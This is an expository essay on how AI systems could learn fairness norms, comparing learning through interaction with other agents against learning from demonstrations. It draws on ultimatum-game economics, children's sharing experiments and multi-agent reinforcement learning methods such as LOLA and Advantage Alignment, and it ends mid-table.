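# How AI systems can learn fairness norms: from interaction with other agents or from demonstrations

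## Fairness norms and two ways to learn them

An AI system that bargains, trades or shares resources has to decide who gets what, and the people and programs it deals with will respond to the result. It can learn to act fairly by interacting with agents that reward it, punish it or refuse its offers, or by training on examples and ratings of fair conduct that people have selected. Researchers have mostly studied these two methods separately, though both lines of research take their terms from the same experiments on how people divide things.

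Fairness here concerns how agents divide gains and burdens among themselves and how they respond to unfair treatment. In much of machine learning, the word instead means that a classifier, such as one that screens loan applications, does not make more errors about one demographic group than about another.

### Ten units and two players

In the ultimatum game, which comes from economics, two agents have 10 units to divide. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, they divide the units as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. They play once, as strangers, without negotiating.

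People rarely play as if they cared only about money. If they did, responders would accept any positive amount, and proposers who knew that would offer the least the rules allow. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 offers from experiments in seven countries. About 71 percent of the offers were between 4 and 5 units out of 10, and fewer than 4 percent were below 2. Responders reject offers below 2 about half the time, according to *A taste for fairness* (Bicchieri, 2005). Larger stakes do not change much. In one Indonesian experiment the stake was worth three months of the subjects' income, and 57 percent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 percent of it. Studies of small-scale societies have produced different figures, but hardly ever the purely selfish split, according to *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (de Jong, Tuyls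 and Verbeeck, 2008).

### Three reasons to offer half

A proposer might offer 5 for different reasons. She may dislike coming out ahead of the other player. She may want as much as she can get but fear that the responder will reject anything lower. Or she may think that people expect an even split in this situation, and go along with it.

The proposer who dislikes being ahead has a fairness preference, which is an agent's own concern for how payoffs are divided, whether or not anyone enforces it. The one who goes along with what people expect follows a fairness norm, which is a standard for dividing gains or burdens that members of a group expect of each other and back with approval or sanctions. The fearful proposer needs neither to make a fair offer, as long as she believes that responders will refuse a bad one.

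One way to separate the motives is the dictator game, which removes the responder's veto and lets the proposer alone decide the split. Offers drop, and in *Why Social Preferences Matter* (2002), Fehr and Fischbacher took the drop as a sign that many proposers in the ultimatum game expect low offers to be rejected. But fear of rejection doesn't fully explain why proposers share. In one dictator experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, only about 20 percent of subjects gave nothing, about 20 percent gave half, and the rest gave something in between.

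Separating a preference from a norm is harder. According to Bicchieri, someone who follows a norm expects others to follow it and believes they expect the same of her, and she behaves differently if those expectations disappear. A stable preference for equal outcomes should persist without them. In *Behaving as expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) tested this with a modified ultimatum game, varying what the players knew about the offers open to the proposer. Fair behaviour and people's views of what was fair both varied with their beliefs about what one ought to do.

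In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) first gave subjects a task that involved no other person, with a rule that earned them nothing and cost them money for as long as they obeyed it. The subjects who obeyed longest later gave more in dictator games and demanded more as ultimatum responders, but they did not make higher ultimatum offers. This fits their account, because even a proposer with no respect for the norm will offer a decent share if she expects the responder to reject a low offer. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also found no link between rule-following and individual contributions to a common pot when they had not sorted the groups by rule-following, which is evidence against the idea that the task just picks out kind people.

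People can obey rules without any concern for payoffs. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a simplified version of the task, in which participants move a circle across a screen and the stated rule is to wait at a red light. Waiting cost them about half of their possible earnings. They were alone and anonymous, and jumping the light hurt nobody, yet between 55 and 70 percent waited. This makes obedience a serious candidate for explaining even splits in bargaining games, but participants did not divide anything here, so we cannot use the result to estimate how much of the even splitting comes from obedience.

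### Reciprocity

Reciprocity means responding to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. It is direct when an agent responds to how its partner has treated it, and indirect when the agent responds to the partner's reputation for how it treated others.

Reciprocity covers two motives that economists tend to distinguish. Fehr and Fischbacher reserve the term for people who repay kindness or hostility even when they gain nothing by it. By their definition, someone who retaliates today to get better treatment tomorrow is only acting in her own interest. De Jong and colleagues use the term more broadly and include a person who is nice because he expects something in return. The broader sense suits learning machines better, because an observer can see how someone plays but usually has to guess why.

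Fehr and Fischbacher don't think people reject offers in one-off games out of a habit carried over from ordinary life, where they meet the same partners again. They describe an experiment in which subjects played ten ultimatum games, each against a new opponent. In one condition the proposer could see the responder's whole record, so responders could benefit from a reputation for toughness. In the other, the proposer knew nothing about the responder's past. They report that the great majority of subjects understood the strategic difference between the two conditions.

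A responder who rejects 2 units out of 10 might be retaliating against the proposer, or might hate having less. The dislike of unequal payoffs is called inequity aversion. It is disadvantageous when one has less than the other and advantageous when one has more. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* (McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken, 2022) isolates it with a game in which the experimenter sets the split and one player accepts or rejects it for both, so there is no greedy partner to punish. Across 104 pairs of adults, players rejected splits that gave them less, whether the reward was candy or tokens for money. They rejected splits that gave them more only when the reward was candy. So inequity aversion exists apart from retaliation, though the advantageous form looks less robust.

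### Putting a number on unfairness

Fehr and Schmidt wrote inequity aversion as a formula, and researchers who build learning agents have since taken it over. For two players it reads:

U = own payoff − α × shortfall − β × excess

The shortfall is how far the player's payoff lies below the other's, and the excess is how far it lies above; whichever does not apply counts as zero. Alpha (α) measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and beta (β) measures how much she dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because most people mind falling behind more than getting ahead. They also require β to be at least 0 and less than 1, but set no upper limit on α. They rule out a β of 1 because they find it implausible that a player would throw away a unit of her payoff just to shrink her lead.

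Suppose a responder with an α of 0.5 is offered 2 out of 10. The proposer would keep 8, so the shortfall is 6, and accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects. At an offer of 2.5, the shortfall is 5 and accepting is also worth 0, which makes 2.5 the lowest acceptable offer. In general, the lowest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α). It rises to a third when α is 1 and stays below a half however large α becomes.

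When a proposer would otherwise keep more than half, giving the responder one more unit lowers her own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap between them by 2. The transfer therefore raises her utility if β exceeds 0.5, and she splits evenly without any pressure from the responder. With a lower β, she keeps as much as she thinks the responder will accept.

Fehr and Schmidt suggest a population in which 30 percent of responders accept any offer, 30 percent insist on at least a quarter of the total, 30 percent on a third, and 10 percent on four ninths. Suppose a completely selfish proposer has 10 units to divide with a responder from this population. Offering nothing succeeds with 30 percent of responders and earns her 3 units on average. Offering 2.5 units earns her 4.5, and offering a third earns her 6. Anything more generous earns her less, so she offers a third, purely because too many responders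 would reject a smaller offer.

Fehr and Schmidt picked these percentages to match ultimatum data, so the match proves little. The better evidence is that the same percentages roughly fit behaviour in several other games, though they call this test crude. The simple formula fails in the dictator game because it allows only an even split or giving nothing, while many people choose something in between. Fehr and Schmidt answer that replacing the straight-line formula with a curved one would allow for this. Bicchieri raises the deeper objection that the formula depends only on who ends up with what, while people also care how the split came about.

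### The prisoner's dilemma

In the other game that recurs in this field, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe two motives for defecting, both present in the prisoner's dilemma: greed (exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one)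 and fear (mutual defection is better than being exploited).

An inequity-averse player who defects against a cooperator ends up 5 ahead, so her 5 units are worth only 5 − 5β to her. Once β exceeds 0.4, that is less than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation. Two players with a β that high can sustain cooperation, but they can also get stuck in mutual defection, because cooperating with a defector is still worse than defecting back. Fehr and Schmidt show that if only one of the two has such a β, mutual defection is the only stable outcome.

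If the players move in turn, though, one fair-minded player may be enough for cooperation. A second mover with a β above 0.4 copies the first mover's choice. A wholly selfish first mover who knows this gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperate much more often than people who choose simultaneously.

### Learning from reward

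In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to make actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected, and less likely if they brought less. Later rewards also count, at a discount for each step of delay, so an action that brings reward now can still be a bad choice if it leads to large losses later.

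Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in a shared environment, where each one's reward depends on what the others do. Learning is harder in this setting because the other agents are learning too. An offer that worked earlier may fail once the responder has learned to hold out for more. An agent that treats the others as a fixed part of the environment (a naive learner) tends to learn to defect in social dilemmas.

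### What each route gives the learner

A system that learns through interaction learns from the consequences of its own actions, which depend on how other agents respond. If it offers 1 of 10 units and the responder refuses, it gets nothing. If it offers 4 and the responder accepts, it keeps 6. It can also offer 3 to see whether the responder accepts. Jean Piaget made the related claim that children learn justice more from dealing with their peers than from adults.

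However, this works only if the partners keep refusing low offers. A responder that also learns only from its own payoff loses something each time it refuses, so it has no reason to keep refusing unless that brings better offers later. Even when the partners do refuse, the learner may learn only to avoid being refused. A successful reward-maximiser trained with the responders described above would end up offering about a third, just like the selfish proposer, and nothing in that training would stop it from keeping everything in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

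A system that learns from demonstrations gets a fixed record of acts and judgements that someone else chose. A demonstration is a record of behaviour offered as an example to copy or to draw inferences from. Preference data are people's or models' judgements of which of several outputs or actions is better. The record might hold a thousand even splits, along with ratings of an 8–2 split as unfair. It can cover cases where the weaker party has no way to object, which is where a learner would learn least from live bargaining. But the learner cannot offer 3 and see what happens, and whoever compiled the record decided which situations and whose opinions to include. A run of even splits also doesn't show why the proposer split evenly, since each of the three proposers who offered 5 would have produced the same record.

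The two routes differ in whether the evidence depends on what the learner does. Either route can involve people or programs, since a learner can play live with people and recorded demonstrations can come from games between programs.

Some work fits both categories. De Jong and colleagues gave learning agents the Fehr–Schmidt formula and had them bargain with one another. Hughes and colleagues built the same formula into the reward of agents in video-game-like worlds. Because players in these worlds earn rewards at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less. In both cases, the designers built in the dislike of inequality, and the agents learned how to act on it by playing with one another, so their fair conduct cannot be attributed to interaction alone.

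Watching others being sanctioned is another mixed case. A learner sees one agent take too much and a second agent fine it. The evidence comes from agents responding to each other, as in live play, but the learner only observes, so it has to infer that it would be fined for doing the same.

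## What children learn from conflict with peers, and what they learn from adults

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued for the importance of peers in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), after questioning children about the rules of marbles and about stories of lying, punishment and sharing. In his account, young children's respect for adults is one-sided. They think a rule is right because a parent or teacher made it. They are in no position to dispute the rule and have little reason to ask what it is for. If a teacher gives one pupil more than the others, they consider that fair.

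Children of the same age don't have that authority over each other. When two boys disagree over whether a shot at marbles counted, neither can overrule the other, and the game ends unless they settle it. So they quarrel, give reasons and strike a bargain. Piaget thought that after enough of these disputes, children stop seeing a rule as an order and come to see it as an agreement among the players, which they can change if everyone consents. He placed the shift in middle childhood. Children of about 8 to 11 insist on strict equality, and from 11 or 12 they begin to allow for circumstances such as age or need.

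*Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments* (Li and Tomasello, 2022) connects the value of quarrelling to Piaget's general theory of learning. A child who hears something that fits her beliefs adds it to them. Something that contradicts her beliefs unsettles her, a state Piaget called disequilibrium, and she has to revise them. A friend who objects to how something is divided can cause this state, because the objection suggests that the child has overlooked something. An adult's objection could do the same, but the child can obey an adult without working out why the adult objected.

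Peers are thought to provide more than equal standing. A child who has to justify a split to another child has a reason to choose one that the other will accept. Repeated contact may also matter. In *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect* (2019), Engelmann and Tomasello argue that children who keep working together see that either of them could do either job, and come to expect the same of whoever does it. A playmate can also walk away from a game that takes two, which gives her leverage over a greedy partner, like the responder's in the ultimatum game.

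### Do young children simply defer to adults?

Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, note that critics faulted Piaget for underestimating very young children and for relying on narrow samples. In one experiment they describe, most 15-month-olds chose a person who had repeatedly divided things equally over one who had divided them unequally. Elliot Turiel, a psychologist influenced by Piaget, proposed that children have separate ideas about morality, convention and personal choice, which develop side by side instead of replacing one another in stages.

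A common way to tell a moral rule from a convention is to ask whether breaking it would be all right if a teacher allowed it. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 30 American four-year-olds this question whenever a child had called an act bad. When one child took more chalk than another, 68 percent of the answers were that it would still not be okay. That is less deference to adults than Piaget's account suggests. But the results were similar for hitting and other such harms (70 percent) and for breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to school (64 percent), where a teacher's permission ought to settle the matter, so the children may just have been sticking to their first verdict.

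The same children rated taking more than another child about as bad as breaking a convention, and less bad than hitting. A separate group of 32 children heard that both characters had helped equally to carry the chalk outside, and they judged the unequal taking no more harshly. At four, American children seem to disapprove of unfairness without seeing it as a serious wrong.

### Arguing with a puppet

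The early evidence that moral argument helps children was correlational. As Li and Tomasello recount, Damon and Killen in 1982 and Kruger in the early 1990s linked moral development to conversations in which children criticise, extend or build on each other's ideas. Kruger thought the benefit came from comparing one's own understanding with another person's and trying to combine the two. In 2000, however, Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer found that such exchanges were not strongly related to moral development. It was more closely related to conversations in which the partner drew out the child's opinions, repeated them back or offered encouragement. None of these researchers controlled what kind of conversation a child had, so children who already reasoned well may have prompted better conversation from their partners.

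Li and Tomasello therefore scripted the partner's responses. Over video calls, 129 American children aged 4 to 5½ listened to stories and discussed with a hedgehog puppet how to divide playtime or cleaning-up between two characters. In most of the stories one character had the better claim, for instance because she had no musical instruments at home while the other had many. Children of this age tend to divide equally whatever the story, so Li and Tomasello counted favouring the character with the better claim as progress. The children were in four groups, because the puppet either agreed or disagreed with a child throughout, and either asked for reasons or did not. The puppet then left for a nap, and all the children judged six new stories about cookies and punishments.

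Over the whole session, children whose puppet agreed with them and didn't ask for reasons favoured the more deserving character 22 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent with disagreement alone, 41 percent with requests for reasons alone, and 38 percent with both. Li and Tomasello suspect that the combination was too much for the children to take in. On the new stories, only disagreement alone made a reliable difference, at 45 percent compared with 24 percent. When Li and Tomasello counted only the choices that children backed with a good reason, the gap shrank to 33 percent compared with 19 percent and fell just short of significance.

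Because Li and Tomasello assigned each child a puppet, these differences are evidence of cause and effect, but it is less clear that disequilibrium was the cause. When a child proposed an equal split between characters with unequal claims, the disagreeing puppet proposed giving more to the one with the better claim. Most children leaned towards equal splits, so the puppet often gave the answer that counted as progress, and the children could have copied it. Copying can't explain why requests for reasons helped during the conversations, since the puppet that agreed and asked why offered no alternative. But that benefit did not reliably carry over to the new stories, where every child had to give reasons.

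The puppet was also a poor substitute for a playmate. An adult operated it, and it accepted whatever reason the child gave with an "Oh, OK." Neither the puppet nor the child had anything to gain or lose from the division. The experiment shows that a few minutes of disagreement can change how children judge other people's shares, but not whether it would change how they divide their own.

### Sharing what two children produced together

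Researchers usually study how children themselves share by giving them windfalls, such as sweets that nobody has earned. Engelmann and Tomasello report that in these experiments children reject splits that give them less from about age 4, but do not reject splits that give them more until about age 8. When two children have to work together for the rewards, for example by both pulling to bring them within reach, even three-year-olds object if one child gets more, whether they themselves got more or less. Some refuse the split, so neither child gets anything. Others accept it and then share with their partner, or ask their partner to share.

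Children did not even things out in the same way if they found the rewards already divided unequally when they entered the room, or if each had worked separately. So effort alone does not explain the sharing. Three-year-olds also gave more to a partner who had contributed more, and excluded one who had contributed nothing.

Occasionally one child took more than half. The other usually protested, often just by saying "I only have one", and the first child almost always then split evenly. Nobody protested when the partner took exactly half, which suggests that children were objecting to inequality and not just trying to get more. These exchanges resemble the quarrels Piaget described more closely than a scripted talk with a puppet does.

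Still, the experiments show how children behave when they need each other, but not what they learn from it. Engelmann and Tomasello believe that years of joint work lead children to treat others as equals in other settings too, which would explain why eight-year-olds turn down unfair advantages in windfall games. Testing this would require giving some children more joint work than others and comparing how they later divide a windfall. The experiments also do not isolate the effect of peers, because children shared equally with a puppet too.

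### Equal shares or equal respect

According to the inequity-aversion view, which the Fehr–Schmidt formula expresses, children who get less than another child object to the gap between the payoffs. Engelmann and Tomasello think they object to being treated as less deserving than the other child, and mind the gap because it is a sign of that treatment.

In one experiment with 3- and 5-year-olds, the child and a partner always ended up with five items each. The partner had either given the child five from her own pile of ten or taken five from the child's pile. A formula based only on the final shares assigns the same value to both outcomes, but when the children later divided items themselves, they were more generous to a partner who had given than to one who had taken. In other experiments, a spinning wheel decided who got more. From age 5, children accepted the smaller share if the wheel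 was unbiased, and even those who lost called the procedure fair. If the wheel was biased, they overrode it and evened out the shares.

These results count against a pure dislike of unequal payoffs, but other accounts can explain them too. A child who is more generous to a giver than to a taker may simply be reciprocating. Shaw and Olson, who ran one of the wheel experiments, think children dislike partiality, and an unbiased wheel favours nobody. Engelmann and Tomasello reply with an experiment in which two puppets always settled on a split that left the child worse off. Children were more likely to be satisfied if the puppets had let them take part in the decision. Engelmann and Tomasello argue that a dislike of partiality does not predict this, whereas being given a say is a sign of respect.

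Engelmann and Tomasello also suggest a more precise test. Suppose a child gets one item and a peer gets four, and nobody else knows, not even the person who handed them out. The child should hardly ever reject the split if children care about respect, but should still reject it if they dislike unequal payoffs.

### Knowing the norm and keeping the stickers

Young children know the norm of equal sharing years before they will give up their own things to follow it. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave four scented stickers each to 102 children aged 3 to 8 at a museum in Boston, and told them the stickers were theirs. In one group, 58 children could leave any number for a later visitor, and then said how many another child in the same position should have left for them. The other 44 only imagined the choice. They said how many stickers they should give, and guessed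 how many an earlier visitor had left for them. In a second study, 59 children predicted how many they would give if given the chance.

The average answers, out of four stickers, were as follows.

| | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually gave | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Said they themselves should give | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Said another child should give | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
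| Guessed another child had given | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| Predicted they would give | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |

At every age, what children said they and others should give did not differ significantly from an even split, but only the 7- and 8-year-olds actually gave close to half. Among children with real stickers to give away, 70 percent of 3- and 4-year-olds gave less than they said another child should give, compared with 58 percent of 5- and 6-year-olds and 24 percent of 7- and 8-year-olds. The figures for the youngest are uncertain because only 11 of them had real stickers.

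Smith and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Young children said that they should share equally too, which suggests they don't think the norm binds only other people. The 3- and 4-year-olds also guessed that the previous child had left them more than half of the stickers, which is evidence against the idea that they keep their own because they expect others to be selfish. Smith and colleagues admit that this guess may have been wishful thinking, since the stickers were for the children themselves.

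Weak self-control was another possible explanation for unequal sharing. The children who faced the real choice also played two games that require holding back a response. In one they had to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun, and in the other they had to ignore instructions from a toy dragon. Children who did better at the first game gave more stickers, but this link disappeared once Smith and colleagues took age into account. Performance in the dragon game was unrelated to sharing. The predictions in the second study also count against a failure of willpower, because the younger children expected to give less than half and so weren't planning to share equally in the first place.

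Smith and colleagues conclude that children give the norm more weight as they grow older. When they asked children to explain what they had just given, references to fairness or kindness rose from 20 percent of the classifiable answers at ages 3 to 4 to 81 percent at ages 7 to 8. In their statistical model, this shift accounted for the whole increase in sharing with age. But the children explained their choices only after making them. A child who has kept all four stickers is likely to say she wanted them, whatever her reason for keeping them, so the explanations may be a result of the choice and not show its cause. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other models could fit the data.

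For Bicchieri, following a norm depends partly on expecting others to follow it. The youngest children seemed to have that expectation and still kept most of their stickers. Smith and colleagues did not measure how much the children had argued with peers or heard from teachers, so their results cannot tell us which experiences lead children to give the norm more weight. The three-year-olds who worked together did share afterward, which suggests that the setting matters. In Smith and colleagues' study, by contrast, the stickers belonged to the child from the start, and the recipient was an absent stranger who had not helped obtain them.

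### What adults' advice does

A single sentence from an adult can change how much children share. In *Do Chinese preschoolers follow adults' suggestions?*, Chen, Zha and colleagues (2025) gave ten chocolates each to 124 children in a Chinese kindergarten, half aged 3 to 4 and half 5 to 6. The experimenter told some children that in their place she would give half, which would be fair. She told the others that she would keep them all, because nobody would know. She then left the room while they decided how many to give to an unfamiliar child. The 5- and 6-year-olds who heard the fair advice gave far more than those who heard the selfish advice. Among the younger children, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

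Chen and colleagues assigned the advice by odd or even student number. This is not true randomisation, but it probably does not explain so large a difference. A bigger drawback is that every child received advice, so there is no way to tell whether the fair advice raised sharing or the selfish advice lowered it. The messages also differed in more than the number of chocolates, since one appealed to fairness and the other promised secrecy.

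In a second experiment, 63 children aged 5 to 6 heard recorded advice from their own teacher and from a teacher at another kindergarten. After their own teacher's advice, they gave an average of 5.4 chocolates if it was fair and 1.5 if it was selfish. After the unfamiliar teacher's advice, they gave an average of 3.8 if it was fair and 5.1 if it was selfish. Chen and colleagues report that this reversal was not significant, but it is strange enough that the experiment should be replicated. They also point out that a classroom teacher has authority and is also familiar, so either could explain why the children followed her advice.

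Nearly all the children in the second experiment (97 percent) identified the equal split as the fair one, yet their teacher's selfish advice lowered what they gave. This is deference to an adult, as Piaget described, but it affected their conduct more than their judgement. Children aged 5 to 6 deferred more than those aged 3 to 4. The experiments measured sharing only moments after the advice, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

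Helping, which usually requires less sacrifice from a child than sharing, shows a different pattern. Forbes and colleagues describe a study by Dahl and colleagues in which parents' praise and encouragement led infants to help more the next time, but only near the start of their second year. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) cites experiments in which a parent's presence or encouragement did not affect how much young children helped, and material rewards made them help less. Adults' encouragement may matter most when a habit of helping is just forming, but these results concern help with simple tasks and may not extend to dividing things.

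### When peers set an unfair example

As children grow older, they take more of their cues from each other. *Distributive fairness during the transition to adolescence* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Ruggeri and colleagues in which younger children were more willing to accept adults' advice about how to divide things, while adolescents preferred advice from peers. Preferring peers' advice does not necessarily make adolescents fairer.

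Liu and colleagues asked 546 Chinese pupils, mostly aged 10 to 12, to divide ten gold coins with a schoolmate they did not know. The pupils played the dictator game and then the ultimatum game, and could exchange the coins they kept for gifts. Before each decision, they saw how another unfamiliar pupil had divided the coins. The examples were always 7–3, then 5–5, then 9–1, with the larger share going to the pupil who divided the coins. In both games, pupils gave less after seeing a more unfair example. In the fifth and sixth grades, the average amount given in the dictator game fell from nearly five coins to about three. The average offer in the ultimatum game fell from about five to about four, even though a low offer risked rejection.

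Fourth-graders were less consistent. In the dictator game they gave less after the 9–1 example than after the others, but the 7–3 example made no clear difference. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues describe these children as holding steady, which doesn't match the results.

The extreme example always came last, so the order may explain some of the final drop. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because offers were highest after the even split, which came in the middle. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a peer's example can make children less generous, but it does not show why. Pupils may have disliked ending up with less than their peers, taken the example as the norm, or used it as a hint when they were unsure what to do. They also never argued with these peers or faced their refusals, so the result does not contradict Piaget's claim about conflict. It shows that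 contact with peers is not enough to make children fair, because children also copy unfair peers.

### Toddlers and culture

Social experience may shape children's expectations about fairness before they can argue about rules. In *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025) showed 54 Swedish 18-month-olds an animation in which a mouse delivered four bananas to two monkeys behind a fence. When the fence came down, one half of the screen showed a 3–1 split and the other a 2–2 split. Thirty-five of the toddlers looked longer at the unequal split. Meristo and colleagues interpret this as surprise, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about what looking times mean.

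The 12 toddlers who attended preschool favoured the unequal side more strongly than the other 42. Neither having siblings nor how often parents mentioned thoughts, wishes and feelings while describing pictures to the child made a reliable difference. These results give only weak support for the influence of peers over family, because the preschool finding is a correlation based on 12 children whose families may have differed in other ways. The difference could also come from preschool teachers, who organise sharing and settle disputes. All the siblings were older than the toddlers, so they were hardly equals in Piaget's sense. An earlier study by Ziv and Sommerville, however, found a link between having siblings and expectations of fairness in infants aged 12 to 15 months.

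Not all infants expect equal shares. Meristo and Zeidler, whose work Meristo and colleagues summarise, compared infants aged 12 to 20 months in Sweden and in two Kenyan communities, the Samburu and the Kikuyu. Swedish infants looked longer at unequal splits, while Samburu infants looked longer at equal ones, as if they expected inequality. Kikuyu infants showed no preference.

Older children also differ between cultures. In Liu and colleagues' study, average offers in the ultimatum game fell from 4.97 coins in the fourth grade to 4.48 in the sixth, whereas in a study they cite, Western children made fairer offers as they grew older. The gap between principle and practice appears to be more widespread. Smith and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which, in most of the cultures, children as young as three divided things equally between two dolls but kept more for themselves when sharing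 with an adult.

Engelmann and Tomasello acknowledge that most of the evidence for their account comes from Western populations. Quarrels with peers may teach children everywhere to favour equal shares, or only to favour whatever division their community expects. To find out which, researchers would have to study such quarrels in places where adults do not already favour equal shares.

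## Reciprocity learned by playing against other learners

When two programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can punish the other's defection by defecting in the next round. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning seldom discover this and usually end up defecting against each other. Researchers had to change the learning rule before agents reliably learned to reciprocate.

### Why naive learners end up defecting

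After each batch of games, a naive learner slightly adjusts its strategy in the way that would have raised its reward if its partner had kept playing the same way. It does not account for how this adjustment will affect what its partner learns next.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting always scores higher in a single game. It also scores higher in every round of a repeated game if the partner's moves don't depend on the learner's. Each agent's updates then make it more likely to defect, until both defect and get 1 point per round instead of 3.

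A naive learner would cooperate with a partner whose policy already rewarded cooperation and punished defection. But early in training, a partner's moves hardly depend on what the learner did last, so each agent learns to defect before the other has learned to reciprocate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 training runs with pairs of naive learners, which averaged −1.98 per round in a version of the game where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection pays −2.

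Learning agents do not always end up defecting. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) cites work by Bertrand and colleagues in which agents started with optimistic estimates of each action's value, trained against themselves, and learned a strategy known as Pavlov. A Pavlov player repeats its last move if the result was good and switches if it was bad.

### When reciprocity pays

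Tit-for-tat is the best-known reciprocal strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Whether a selfish partner should cooperate with it depends on how much later rewards count. If each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor δ, the partner's options are worth the following.

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Payoffs by round | Total | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
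|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 3/(1 − δ) | 5.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1 … | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 5.7 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 5/(1 − δ²) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 26.3 |

Cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation is harder to deter, because a player who cooperates after each defection is forgiven and can exploit the partner again. Cooperation does at least as well as alternating only when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

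No other plan can do better than the best of these three. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on its partner's last one, so the partner needs to decide only what to do when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and what to do when it is about to defect. Cooperation is therefore a best reply when δ is at least 2/3. If δ is the chance of another round, this threshold corresponds to a one-in-three chance that any given round is the last.

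This calculation assumes that the partner already reciprocates. Two agents that both start from scratch still need a way to learn to reciprocate.

### Learning rules that anticipate the other's learning

Opponent shaping is training that accounts for how an agent's actions change what the other agents learn. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (Foerster et al.) introduced it with a method called LOLA. A naive learner maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given the two agents' policy parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. A LOLA agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive opponent would take next. That step depends on the LOLA agent's own policy, so the agent can influence it. For example, if the agent becomes more likely to punish defection, the opponent's next step will be towards cooperation.

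Pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for naive learners, and averaged −1.06 per round. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The pair did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent, which shaped the other's learning, gained more.

LOLA has proved hard to build on. The agent needs its opponent's parameters or an estimate of them, and estimates work less well. Foerster and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents collect red and blue coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents took their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they had to estimate them. LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play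 each other. According to *COLA* (2022), this makes them "arrogant", meaning that each tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. The computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, so LOLA cannot be used on large language models.

### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

Duque and colleagues found a rule, which they call Advantage Alignment, that takes less computation. The advantage of a move is how much more reward it brings, including later rewards, than the agent averages in the same situation. Ordinary training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely.

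Duque and colleagues assume that the opponent wants to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more it expects that action to earn. An agent can then influence its opponent through what the opponent's actions earn. Suppose the opponent makes a move that turns out well for the agent. If the agent responds in later rounds by helping the opponent, that move becomes more valuable to the opponent, which will make it more often. After a move that turned out badly, the agent should do the opposite. For two agents, this leads to a small change in the advantage used in training:

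adjusted advantage = own advantage + w × γ × track record × other's advantage

The own advantage and the other's advantage belong to the current round. The track record is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every round that has passed since. The weight w sets the strength of the effect. (Duque and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the Fehr–Schmidt formula.)

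The added term can push in either direction, depending on two signs.

| | The act helps the other agent | The act hurts the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has done well so far | More likely | Less likely |
| The agent has done badly so far | Less likely | More likely |

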